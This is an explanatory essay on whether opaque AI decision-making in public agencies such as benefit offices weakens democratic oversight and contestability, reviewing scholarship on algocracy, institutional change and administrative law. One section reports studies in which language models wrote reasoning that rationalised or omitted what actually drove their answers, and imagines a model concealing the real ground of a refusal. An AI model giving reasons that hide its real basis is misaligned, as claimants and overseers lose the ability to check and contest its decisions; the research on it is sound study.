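# How opaque AI decision-making could weaken democratic institutions, and how to tell this from ordinary institutional change

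## What is democratic decay, and how could automated decisions cause it?

Democratic decay is the gradual weakening of democratic rules and norms in a country that still holds elections and keeps its formal institutions. Constitutional lawyers and political scientists developed the idea mostly to describe what elected leaders do to courts, legislatures and electoral rules. Some scholars now apply it to public authorities' growing reliance on AI-mediated decisions, meaning decisions about a person or a policy that software makes, scores, ranks or drafts, whether or not an official signs them. They argue that if outsiders cannot find out how the software reaches its results, an agency or a tribunal can keep its name and legal powers while it loses its function, and power moves to whoever controls the system.

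### The chain of democratic control

An unemployment benefit claim involves every step by which a democracy controls its officials. Voters elect a legislature, which passes a law that pays people without jobs as long as they are "actively seeking work". An agency writes guidance on that phrase, hires staff and runs the offices. An official then has to decide whether a claimant who spent the month on a welding course and applied for two jobs meets the condition, which the wording does not settle. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, identify this kind of rule as one that leaves administrators discretion, since somebody must judge what counts as seeking work and which jobs a person has to accept. If the official refuses the claim, the claimant receives a letter with reasons and can appeal to a tribunal, which can reverse the refusal.

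Voters give the scheme its purpose and can remove the politicians who run it badly. The legislature sets the conditions in public, where opponents can attack them. The agency keeps thousands of decisions roughly consistent. The official fits the rule to facts that no legislator foresaw, such as the welding course. The claimant knows things not in the file and is often the first to spot a mistake. The tribunal corrects that mistake and, when many appeals succeed on the same ground, gives the agency and the legislature a reason to change the rule.

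The chain therefore carries information up as well as orders down. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop with three stages. People send in demands and information, institutions process them, and institutions then report back in a form that people can understand and dispute. In their account, government stays healthy only while each stage affects the next. Democratic oversight and contestability keep the stages connected. Democratic oversight is the power of voters, legislatures, auditors, courts and the press to learn what government does, demand reasons and compel change. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. Neither has ever worked perfectly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that organised and wealthy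 groups have long had more say than others, and claim only that AI can make such inequalities worse.

### Coded rules, risk scores and language models

Agencies use different kinds of software in this chain. The oldest is the coded rule, in which a programmer writes the agency's reading of the law as explicit instructions, for example to stop payment when a claimant logs fewer than eight job applications in a month. Anyone with the code and some training can trace the result, but a fixed threshold has replaced the official's judgement in cases like that of the claimant on the welding course.

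To build a statistical risk score, analysts take past cases with known outcomes and fit a model that relates features of the claimants to an outcome such as overpayment. They then use the model to score new claims, and the agency chooses how high a score must be before an investigator opens the file. The score measures how closely a claimant resembles earlier claimants who were overpaid, so it can be accurate on average and still give an individual claimant no specific allegation to respond to.

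Language models generate text using patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. An official might use one to summarise a case file or draft a refusal letter. An agent, which is a language model with access to other software, can also look up records and take steps in a case by itself. These systems can give fluent reasons for a result, but those reasons may not be what produced it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list such unfaithful reasoning traces among the limitations that make institutions more opaque.

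Opacity means that affected people or overseers cannot find out how a decision was made, and its extent varies considerably between kinds of system. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, contrasts a database query with an AI system that suggests denying someone a benefit. Administrators can follow the query's logic step by step, but they may be unable to explain or reproduce the AI system's reasoning. Kingsmith (2026), in *From rule of law to rule of algorithm*, also distinguishes earlier predictive systems, which classified and ranked citizens, from generative AI, which shapes the information citizens act on. In a benefit office, for example, a chatbot might tell claimants what their rights are before they decide whether to use them.

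Governments already use all this at some scale. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The growth rate is less certain. Global Government Forum put the rise over 2024 at 105%, while Brookings, working from a higher total for 2024, put it at 69%. Some of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to list research uses it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The federal inventory omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and about 9% of its entries are retired uses. Agencies also report off-the-shelf commercial AI in consolidated form instead of use by use, under the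 White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

Far fewer entries concern decisions about people. Agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact", a category for AI that serves as the principal basis for an outcome. At the Social Security Administration, Brookings found 17 uses, about half of the agency's list, that support service delivery and benefits processing. The 445 figure probably undercounts consequential AI-mediated decisions. Agencies put another 110 uses in a category for systems that looked high-impact but that they judged were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the principal-basis test is "extremely narrow". The test is also hard to apply when software informs a human who then decides, as the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler pointed out, and benefit offices normally work this way.

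### Decay, backsliding and retrogression

Whether a badly automated benefit office is related to democratic decline depends partly on how one defines decline. The constitutional scholar Tom Daly uses "democratic decay" broadly, to mean the incremental degradation of the structures and substance of liberal constitutional democracy. In a 2016 essay, Nancy Bermeo defines "democratic backsliding" more narrowly, as the state-led weakening or elimination of the institutions that sustain a democracy, typically by an elected executive who removes checks on executive power one at a time. The law professors Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg use "constitutional retrogression" to mean a slow and simultaneous erosion of competitive elections, the rights to speak and associate, and the rule of law in courts and administration.

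These writers are all interested in change that stays inside the law, which an observer watching only for a coup or a cancelled election would miss. In *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, an interview with Gultasli, Huq described democratic erosion in the United States as proceeding "under the cover of law". His examples were the drawing of electoral districts to secure one party's seats and a Supreme Court ruling that widened the president's power to dismiss officials, including prosecutors.

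The three accounts differ in how well they cover automated decisions. Bermeo's term applies only where a leader uses automated systems on purpose to escape a check, which excludes an agency that buys a risk score to save money. Retrogression is closer, because claimants rely on the rule of law in administration. But Huq and Ginsburg require erosion in all three areas, and a country can run a terrible benefits system while its elections stay competitive and its press stays free. Daly's broader idea includes decline that nobody intended, but almost any deterioration in public administration might then qualify, so the mechanism of change needs a closer description.

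### How institutions change while keeping their names

Political scientists have such a description. In the 2005 collection *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen argued that small adjustments can add up to a transformation without a sudden break. Mahoney and Thelen adopted their scheme in 2010 and sorted gradual change by what happens to the old rules. The third column below gives Mahoney and Thelen's examples, and the last column applies the same idea to the benefit office.

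| Mode | What happens | Example from Mahoney and Thelen | In a benefit office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones, suddenly or as people defect to them | Market institutions gradually overtake state-controlled ones in China and Cuba | A new law makes a score decisive and ends the official's assessment |
| Layering | New rules join the old ones and alter how they work | A voucher option beside an existing system of neighbourhood schools | Claims must pass a software check before an official sees them |
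| Drift | Rules stay the same while circumstances change their effect | Japan's ruling party left parliamentary seats where they were as people moved to the cities | Software multiplies refusals while the tribunal's staff stays the same size |
| Conversion | People turn unchanged rules to a new purpose | The YMCA moves from a religious mission to community work | The agency uses its power to collect data for payments to pick out suspects |

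Mahoney and Thelen also predict which mode to expect, based on how easily defenders of the existing arrangement can block change and how much discretion the rules leave to those who apply them. When defenders can easily block change, layering is more likely if discretion is low, and drift if it is high. When defenders are weak, displacement is more likely if discretion is low, and conversion if it is high. Automation complicates the prediction because it changes how much discretion there is and who holds it. Once programmers have turned "actively seeking work" into a threshold, the caseworker has less discretion to interpret the law, and what remains has moved to the people who set the threshold.

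The scheme has limits. Galvin and Hacker note that drift and conversion often overlap, since officials can reinterpret a rule while its surroundings shift. Béland and Powell report the complaint that such concepts describe episodes of change without explaining them. Calling a new fraud score "layering" does not explain why the agency bought it or establish whether democracy is worse off. Displacement also has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, somebody removes the old rule. In the loose sense, the rule survives but another body decides in practice, as when officials keep the legal power to judge a claim but approve whatever the software proposes. Fears about AI mostly concern displacement in the loose sense, which is harder to detect from legal texts.

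### The hypothesis in four links

Put together, the argument that opaque systems weaken democratic institutions has four links.

1. A system is opaque. The claimant, the tribunal or the auditor cannot find out how it reached its result.
2. Oversight weakens. Appeals fail for want of reasons to attack, and legislators cannot tell whether the agency follows their law.
3. The institution's function passes to the system. Officials and tribunals still exist, but the software settles what they used to settle.
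4. Power gathers with those who control the system, whether they are agency designers, political leaders or the companies that supply it.

Writers have argued for each of these steps, but few have argued for the whole sequence. On the first two, Kingsmith writes that the layered opacity of generative AI dissolves "the chains of public answerability" between transparency and accountability. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute what they call "unauditable authority" to a combination of opacity, barriers to access and the sheer number of decisions. This is more plausible than blaming opacity alone, because a tribunal can question a difficult system if it has time and the right to see documents, but may fail to question even a simple one if it has a thousand cases a week. On the last two steps, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that a government that buys advanced AI also takes on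 the values its developer built into it, which moves authority over those values from elected officials to the developer. Huq, interviewed by Gultasli, judged that AI is currently concentrating power rather than spreading it.

Some evidence already bears on the second link. US agencies must publish information about testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals for their high-impact uses of AI. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation. A blank entry does not prove that the safeguard is absent. Friedler told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs might still take the precautions it had described a year earlier and no longer described. But nobody outside the agency, including legislators and journalists, can check a safeguard that the agency does not disclose. Several agencies amended their entries around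 a compliance deadline in April 2026.

The sequence can also stop at any point, so evidence that one step has occurred is not evidence that the next has. If an auditor can compare the results for different groups of claimants without understanding the model, an opaque system leaves oversight intact. Officials may ignore the software. Even where a system does take over the function, the legislature could gain power, because a coded rule that follows the statute exactly returns power from caseworkers to elected representatives.

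Some versions of the hypothesis include a feedback loop. Claimants who receive decisions without usable reasons stop expecting them, and fewer appeal. The agency then learns of fewer errors, legislators receive fewer complaints, and the next automated system meets less resistance. This fits Mahoney and Thelen's observation that rules depend on shared understandings, and that when those understandings shift, an institution can change in practice while its formal rules stay the same. The feedback loop is hard to test because appeals would also fall if decisions had improved.

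### Hartzog and Silbey against Perlman

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, make a far more sweeping claim in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, where they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". By institutions they mean the shared norms of a field such as law, education or journalism, rather than the courts, schools and newspapers that put those norms into practice. Their article, which the UC Law Journal published in 2026, attributes the harm to the technology's design. In an early draft, they stated explicitly that AI systems would do this damage even when people used them exactly as their makers intended.

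They give three mechanisms. AI undermines expertise, because people who hand skilled work to a machine stop practising it and the institution no longer passes the skill on. It short-circuits decision-making by removing the points where someone lower down might hesitate, object or refer the question upwards, which is where institutions learn. And it isolates people from the colleagues and strangers they would otherwise have to cooperate with, so fewer of them come to feel bound by an institution's roles and rules. The first two could easily happen in the benefit office. New officials who only confirm scores never learn to assess a claimant, and after some years nobody there could tell when a score was wrong. The third has less to do with government decisions.

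Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied in January 2026 that critics who say AI destroys institutions are implicitly comparing its effects with institutions as they ought to function, though real courts and universities fall well short of that (abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*). A person who cannot afford a lawyer, for example, has to choose between imperfect help from a chatbot and no help. Perlman wants critics to ask when generative AI might relieve existing failures and when it might deepen them, and he considers predictions of both doom and utopia too simple.

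The two sides are discussing somewhat different technologies. Hartzog and Silbey include facial recognition and automated content moderation along with language models, while Perlman responds to an argument about generative AI. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus, who admires Hartzog and Silbey's paper, wanted the word "generative" in its title because he thought its argument applied mainly to current approaches rather than every possible kind of AI. The difference matters a lot for benefit decisions, because an argument about chatbots and lost expertise may not apply to a coded rule that a legislature can read.

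To support their claim about design, Hartzog and Silbey would need to show that institutions lose expertise and the capacity for dissent after they adopt AI, that comparable institutions without AI do not, and that the loss occurs even where institutions trained their staff and kept appeals open. A few disasters would not prove this, because bad management could also have caused them. Perlman needs less evidence, but he would still need cases in which an actual institution did its work better with AI than it had before and remained as answerable. Better access for individuals would not be enough, because a claimant could write a stronger appeal with a chatbot's help and still send it to an agency where no one can explain the refusal.

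The law professor Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, considered the baseline question somewhat beside the point. He pointed out that trust in institutions and respect for their hierarchies were falling long before generative AI, which makes it harder to identify AI as the cause. As an example, he cited the staff revolt at the New York Times in 2020, after which the newspaper's publisher dismissed its opinion editor. AI might then be speeding up a decline that had already begun. If Horwitz is right, a decline that follows the arrival of AI proves little by itself, and researchers have to show that institutions are declining faster than they were before.

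## Why would opacity undermine democracy, when human officials are opaque too?

Horwitz's point about baselines applies to benefit offices too. Long before agencies bought risk scores, officials refused claims without recording their reasons, and some could not have explained them. Democracies tolerated this, so anyone who argues that opaque software weakens oversight has to show what the software adds to the existing problem. The answer depends partly on why the software is opaque.

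### What disclosure can cure

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of algorithms to three sources. The owner may keep the system secret. People may lack the specialist skill needed to read the code. Or a model trained on data may classify cases in a way that matches no concept a human would use, so that even its programmers cannot follow it. Disclosure removes secrecy, but it helps with lack of skill only if somebody reads the system on the claimant's behalf, and it does much less about the third problem.

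If the benefit agency keeps its threshold of eight job applications a month secret, publishing the rule solves the problem immediately. The usual objection is that claimants would then game the rule. The law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who proposed opening up credit-scoring systems, dismissed that concern because it lacked credible evidence.

Opacity is harder to deal with when it comes from people's lack of technical skill. In *Legitimacy and Automated Decisions* (2022), the philosopher Bartek Chomanski imagines a city that must consult residents before changing a law, but holds the meeting at a site reachable only by helicopter, so almost nobody can attend even though everyone is allowed to. He thinks a government does much the same when it publishes code and calls its decisions comprehensible. Learning to read code takes time and money, and the people most affected by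 welfare software tend to have the least of both. Most other voters have no reason to learn, because they never expect to deal with the software. When some cities put their planning maps online to draw residents into decisions, participation did not rise, probably because residents thought the software wasn't worth learning.

Chomanski's standard is demanding because it requires each affected person to be able to understand the system. Few people can read a social security statute either, so they rely on advisers, journalists and opposition politicians who can. Similarly, one person who can read a coded rule can help everyone subject to it. Publishing code therefore improves oversight where such readers exist and somebody pays them, so oversight depends on legal aid and audit budgets as much as on software.

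An expert with full access to a complex learned model can run it on test cases, measure its errors and compare its results for different groups, but even she may be unable to explain why one claimant scored 71 and another 64. Researchers do build models that are easier to interpret, though these are sometimes less accurate. But "interpretable" in that field often means interpretable by other trained researchers, which does not help a tribunal much.

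### Danaher's argument

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) makes the best-known philosophical case against this kind of opacity. Danaher uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind public decisions, and so structure and limit what the people making those decisions can do. Officials may still hold their posts and sign every decision under such a system.

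Danaher treats the covert collection of personal data as a problem of privacy, and opacity as a problem of legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to make and enforce binding decisions about people. Some philosophers say a procedure's legitimacy depends on its results, while others say it depends on how the procedure treats people, whatever the results. Danaher thinks both count. A court that tortured witnesses would be illegitimate even if torture made its verdicts more accurate, and so would a respectful procedure that reliably led to disaster.

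He took his model from the philosopher David Estlund, who examined an argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. The argument starts from the premise that some outcomes are better than others, regardless of how people reached them, and that procedures should be designed to produce the better ones. In any society, some people know more than the rest about which outcomes are better, so procedures would work better if these people held most or all of the authority. Authority therefore seems more legitimate when experts hold it.

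Estlund rejects that conclusion without having to deny that experts exist. People who live under a coercive procedure are owed a justification in terms they can understand. Rule by experts may fail to provide one, either because the experts cannot put what they know into words or because nobody else can understand their explanations.

Danaher's own argument puts software where Estlund had experts:

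1. A legitimate decision procedure must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems leaves less room for either.
3. Such reliance is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse. Human storekeepers group similar goods together. Amazon's software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so unrelated goods sit side by side and workers need the software to plot a route to any item. The workers know the purpose of this arrangement and may well approve of it, but they could not run the warehouse without the software. Danaher fears that government could gradually reach the same position by adopting systems that are easy to follow and then adding others on top until no one understands the whole.

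Danaher gives three reasons for the second premise, which is an empirical claim. Trade secrecy and official secrecy protect many systems. Learned models are hard to interpret. And new software is usually built on older code written by several teams, so the output depends on interactions that no single person has examined. None of these reasons applies strongly to a short coded rule like the eight-application threshold. Danaher was writing mainly about data mining, and his argument is considerably stronger for a risk score.

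The first premise is more controversial. Danaher argues that citizens need to know more than that the tax authority's software picks out likely evaders. In his view, respect for people as moral equals requires that they can examine and criticise the factors the system uses, though they need not understand every detail. He does not say how much detail is enough, which is what most practical disputes are about.

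Chomanski suggests a more modest version, in which a lack of comprehension and informed participation is a prima facie reason to think a decision less legitimate. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, and a government that wants to use an opaque system has to justify doing so. This version is easier to defend than a flat prohibition, but it means that good enough results might outweigh the loss.

### Resistance and accommodation

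If algocracy is a threat, governments could refuse to use such systems, which Danaher calls resistance. He doubts this would work, because the technologies that supply the data are now part of ordinary life and people barely notice them. He also doubts it would be right, because tax agencies are short of staff and software that finds evasion brings in money for public services. Danaher also takes seriously a suggestion by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automation might protect minorities from the implicit bias of human investigators. Zarsky even suggested that privileged majorities dislike automated profiling because they can rely on human profilers to favour them. Danaher does not endorse this, since programmers can build their own biases into the software, but he thinks careful design might reduce those biases.

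The alternative is accommodation, which means keeping the systems and finding ways for people to continue taking part. Danaher considers four and finds problems with each.

- **Human review.** European data protection law already required it for some automated decisions. But a reviewer cannot review what no human can interpret. If the law permitted only interpretable systems, citizens and judges would still depend on specialists to explain them, which brings back rule by experts.
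- **Enhancing people.** Drugs or implants that improved memory and reasoning might narrow the gap between citizens and experts. They would not enable anyone to follow a calculation over billions of data points.
- **Watching the authorities.** Citizens could record officials as officials record them. Recordings provide evidence about what officials did, but they do not explain a decision that software shaped.
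- **Personal software.** Each citizen could have an AI assistant to interpret the government's systems. Somebody else would have to build the assistant, governments and large companies would still hold the larger datasets, and users might simply defer to it. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, a top-ranked player could be a handicap because he second-guessed the machine too often.

Danaher concludes that some mixture of legal review and enhancement is the most viable answer, and he is pessimistic about getting it in time.

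The idea of a personal assistant has held up better than the idea of implants. A claimant can now ask a chatbot to explain a refusal letter and draft an appeal, which makes the law easier to understand. But the chatbot can't tell the claimant what an agency's unpublished threshold is, and if it has never had access to the agency's model, it can only guess why the model produced a particular score.

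Danaher sets a high bar in his objection to human review. He acknowledges that citizens already depend on experts for many public decisions, but replies that this dependence is a compromise worth overcoming if possible. Perhaps he is right. But if reliance on specialists is enough to count against a procedure, it also counts against drug approval and monetary policy, and opaque software is another case of an old problem. Showing that software makes democracy worse requires comparing it with the officials it replaces.

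### Is opacity wrong in itself?

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher's account oversimplifies. Opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have those obligations in the relevant sense. The standards philosophers use to judge human rulers therefore apply less strongly to algorithms, and anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new argument.

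The first part of this improves on Danaher by replacing a vague question, whether people understand the system well enough, with questions that a court or an auditor could answer. They could determine whether the claimant on the welding course lost the chance to contest the finding against her, and whether the legislature could find out if the agency was applying its law. Even when nobody can interpret a model, claimants might still be able to contest findings and the legislature might still be able to check the agency, if the agency publishes its error rates and an official reconsiders every disputed refusal from scratch. Claimants and the legislature might lose these abilities under a simple rule that the agency keeps secret.

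The second part matters less for the cases here, because Volkov's question is about a political system in which an algorithm oversees the governing. In a benefit office, the agency still has a legal duty to give claimants reasons. Software cannot take on that duty, and buying a risk score does not release the agency from it. Volkov's argument would become more pressing if a legislature made the software the legal decision-maker.

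### The double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Most people who object to opaque software assume that human officials can explain themselves, which Zerilli and colleagues think is much too generous. They review evidence that human decision-making has serious transparency problems of its own, and argue that AI often does little worse and sometimes better.

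Chomanski cites a 2010 review by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer, which found that the reasons judges give for sentences are not a reliable guide to what influenced those sentences. In one study of bail hearings, judges said they weighed a complex set of considerations, always including the defendant's ties to the community. But when the researchers analysed the decisions, they found that the prosecutor's recommendation was what predicted them. A later study replicated the finding outside the original setting. Judges are highly trained, work in public and know that a higher court may read their reasons, so there is no obvious reason to expect more reliable explanations from a caseworker with a heavy caseload.

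Chomanski goes further with a series of stories about Queen Oona, who tries criminal cases and is swayed by hunger and by whether her polo team has won. A sage who never explains herself begins to advise Oona, and independent auditors find that the verdicts become more accurate. Later the auditors find that the sage does better alone than the two do together, so Oona defers to the sage whenever they disagree. Chomanski thinks a defendant should welcome both changes. He compares the sage with a queen whose experience has made her much more accurate, although she sometimes cannot explain how she reached a verdict. He argues that if people would accept that queen's verdicts, they should accept equally accurate ones from the sage.

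Chomanski supports the comparison with studies in which statistical tools, or people advised by them, predicted more accurately than people alone. However, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, was no more accurate than people without expertise. A 2020 study replicated that result, but also found that the tool was more accurate than people in conditions closer to those of a real court. Chomanski sets aside the question of whether greater accuracy comes with bias.

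The story also assumes that the auditors are trustworthy and independent, and that they know which defendants were guilty. A democracy with auditors like that for its benefit software would be overseeing the software well, even if claimants didn't understand it. The hypothesis about democratic decay concerns democracies that lack such auditors. Oona is also a monarch, and accuracy may be all that a defendant can ask of a queen, but voters also want to know what policy the court is following and to be able to change it. An opaque sage might judge guilt very accurately while applying a view of the law that no legislature adopted.

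Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, the demand for more transparent AI is mistaken. The research on judges bears only on the first premise, and even decisive evidence for it would not establish the second. A government that learned its judges' reasons were unreliable could reasonably try to make both judges and software more transparent. It might even start with the software, since an agency can specify what a new system must record before buying it but cannot redesign a judge. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, though only for two kinds of situation.

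The bail researchers found the gap between judges' reasons and their decisions by comparing many decisions with the facts of the cases, without access to the judges' minds. Auditors can use the same method on software, usually more easily, because they can run the same invented case through it a thousand times. The double-standard argument is therefore strong against a demand for an account of a model's inner workings before any official may use it, but much weaker against a demand for records and testing.

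Oversight of government has always depended on the few people affected enough to complain or appeal, and on the lawyers and reporters who took up their cases, rather than on most voters. Chomanski suggests that voters may have little to lose from algocracy, because most of them already know so little about how government reaches decisions. He may be right about most voters, but the people who provide oversight need the reasons for those decisions.

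### Adequate reasons instead of full understanding

Lawyers have a more practical answer to Danaher. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that American administrative law has never required anything close to total transparency. They distinguished "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which requires government to justify it. On their account, an agency that uses machine learning can satisfy the duty to give reasons by explaining the algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Courts need not require a complete account of a model's internal workings, since they do not require a neuron-by-neuron account of an official's thinking.

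This fits the way agencies justify general policies. If the benefit agency adopts a fraud score, it can say what the score predicts, which data it uses and how often it was wrong in trials. A court can then decide whether adopting the score was reasonable. Danaher would presumably object that the agency's description is too coarse. The disagreement narrows if the agency must also disclose the factors in the score, because citizens can then criticise specific factors.

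An explanation of the policy may still be useless to an individual, since knowing that a score is generally accurate does not help a claimant understand why the agency stopped her payments. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2018 that agencies and companies give people counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different to change the decision. The agency might tell the claimant on the welding course that eight applications instead of two would have kept her payments going. It could produce this explanation without examining the model's inner workings. Chomanski objects that she would still need technical skill to verify the statement, but a tribunal with the power to rerun the case could do that for her.

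Another limit of a counterfactual is that it shows the claimant how to satisfy the system, when her best argument may be that the system is wrong. The statute says "actively seeking work", and a welding course is a sensible way to do that. To make this argument, she needs to know how the agency reads the law. Muralidharan and Savulescu are probably broadly right that openness about an algorithm's inner workings is not the best way to secure procedural fairness or contestability. A justification she can dispute will usually help her more than a diagram of the model.

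All these proposals assume that the stated reason has some dependable connection with the decision.

### Are the obstacles new, or only larger?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that a caseworker may act on intuition and write nothing down. In their view, AI is different because it combines three obstacles: nobody can verify the explanations, there are too many decisions to review, and the law may keep investigators out. They allow that each obstacle might be manageable alone.

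The best reason to think AI opacity is new is that an AI's explanations cannot be reliably checked. When an official gives a reason, a lawyer can cross-examine her under oath, call her colleagues and compare her testimony with her notes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that there is no reliable equivalent for a language model, whose displayed reasoning may not be the reasoning it performed. They suspect this gap comes from how these systems work and that better training will not remove it.

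The bail studies should temper this point a little, because cross-examination is much better at exposing lies and contradictions than at exposing a sincere judge who is wrong about her own motives. Software can also be tested in a way that no court can test a person, by changing one fact and running the decision again. The new problem, then, is that tribunals have procedures for questioning people but few for experimenting on systems, and they may be tempted to treat a system like a witness when it gives fluent reasons.

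The obstacle is smaller with other software. When a program applies a coded rule, the record of its steps is the reason for the decision. A risk score comes with no reasons unless someone adds a separate method to estimate which factors mattered.

The volume of AI decisions is mostly an old problem on a larger scale. An AI system can process millions of cases where a caseworker handles hundreds, and courts cannot examine millions of cases one at a time. Courts never examined every decision made by the thousands of caseworkers at large welfare agencies either, and relied on appeals and samples instead. Sampling should work better when one system decides every case, because the same error will recur and a single correction will fix it everywhere.

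On the other hand, the error reaches everyone before anybody notices. When a thousand caseworkers apply a law, some usually interpret it better than others, and the inconsistency alerts lawyers that something is wrong. Uniform mistakes produce no such warning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that automated auditors can compensate, because explaining decisions faithfully and detecting anomalies reliably are harder than the original task, and some human eventually has to understand and trust the auditor. That is a good argument against leaving oversight to software, but it does not show that a human auditor with a well-chosen sample would fail.

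Governments have always kept files secret, and contractors have always claimed confidentiality, but these legal barriers can now protect a model that makes decisions. A legislative committee can summon an official who has a reputation and a job to lose, but a model has neither, and trade secrecy or a contract may keep investigators from examining its weights and training data. A tribunal may therefore find that the only full record of how the state decides belongs to a company. Legal barriers are in principle the easiest obstacle to remove, because legislatures write trade secret law and agencies sign the contracts, but Danaher warned against underestimating the commercial and governmental interests opposed to removing them.

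These obstacles do more damage together than separately. Auditors can make up for an explanation they cannot verify by testing the system, and they can handle millions of decisions by drawing their own sample, but both require access. If a contract denies it, outsiders have only the agency's account of its software. Access is therefore the first condition to check in any real case, before the complexity of the model.

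### Do language models give their real reasons?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rely on a 2025 paper by Arcuschin and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, which tested whether a language model's written reasoning reflects what determined its answer. Arcuschin's team asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models tended to answer yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a coherent argument each time. Since the two answers contradict each other, at least one of the arguments must have been a rationalisation. In the revised version of the paper, the rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 0.04% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering.

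This method detects only rationalisations that end in contradiction, so the low figure is less reassuring than it looks. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested for omissions. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning left out a hint that had evidently changed the answer.

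Developers have since replaced all these models, and exam questions are very different from benefit claims, so the percentages are not error rates for refusal letters. But the hint experiment does resemble a real risk. A model could recommend refusal because a caseworker's note says the claimant "seems evasive", then write two careful paragraphs about her job applications without mentioning the note, and the letter would look better reasoned than most human ones.

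Whether such a letter satisfies a duty to give reasons depends on what the duty is for. The letter may be good enough if the aim is to give the claimant a case to answer. It states a ground, she can dispute the facts, and the tribunal can decide whether they justify refusal, whatever the model was responding to. But if the duty is meant to let an overseer find out what is driving the agency's decisions, the letter provides almost no evidence, because a thousand such letters could all cite job applications when the refusals actually depended on the caseworkers' notes.

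The duty therefore has to include evidence that the letter can be checked against. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want agencies to keep a record of each decision, including the inputs, the model and prompt versions, and the sources the system consulted, and want officials to be able to test how the output changes when the inputs change. In the welding case, the agency would run the file again without the note about evasiveness, then with eight job applications instead of two, and give the tribunal both results along with the letter.

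## Who makes policy when legal rules are turned into software?

A tribunal that reran the file of the claimant on the welding course would learn that eight job applications were enough and two were too few, but not who had picked eight. The legislature wrote "actively seeking work", and somebody turned the phrase into a number before any claimant applied. In older benefit offices, the official at the counter largely made that choice. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that such officials, whom he called street-level bureaucrats, effectively make public policy, because their routines and ways of coping with the workload determine what people get. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) asked who holds that power when computers handle the cases.

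### From the counter to the system

Officials in the Dutch education ministry once awarded student grants by judging each applicant's talent and need, with very few rules. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

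The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating each step forced it to standardise the steps before it, so officials lost some room for judgement. By the early 1980s, officials were still legally responsible for the assessment but could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. Bovens and Zouridis call an agency at this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. The Student Finance Act of 1986 then set out the assessment in great detail. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer made and printed the decisions, and an official assessed an application only if the student objected.

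From about 1996 the clerks began to disappear too, as students entered their own data and the agency took income figures from the tax authorities. The agency was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, in which software decides individual cases and the people who design the software have the discretion that caseworkers once had.

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge could hear the case. The government then moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law. A camera now photographs the number plate, and a central collection agency sends a fixed fine without anyone looking at the case. At first the agency did not print its telephone number on the notices. Under the old system, a driver who proved that a road sign was missing could get the fine reduced, but by 2002 the law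 no longer allowed this.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Support the official | Lead the process | Decide |
| Human involvement in a case | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
| Central staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with none for those who carry them out |

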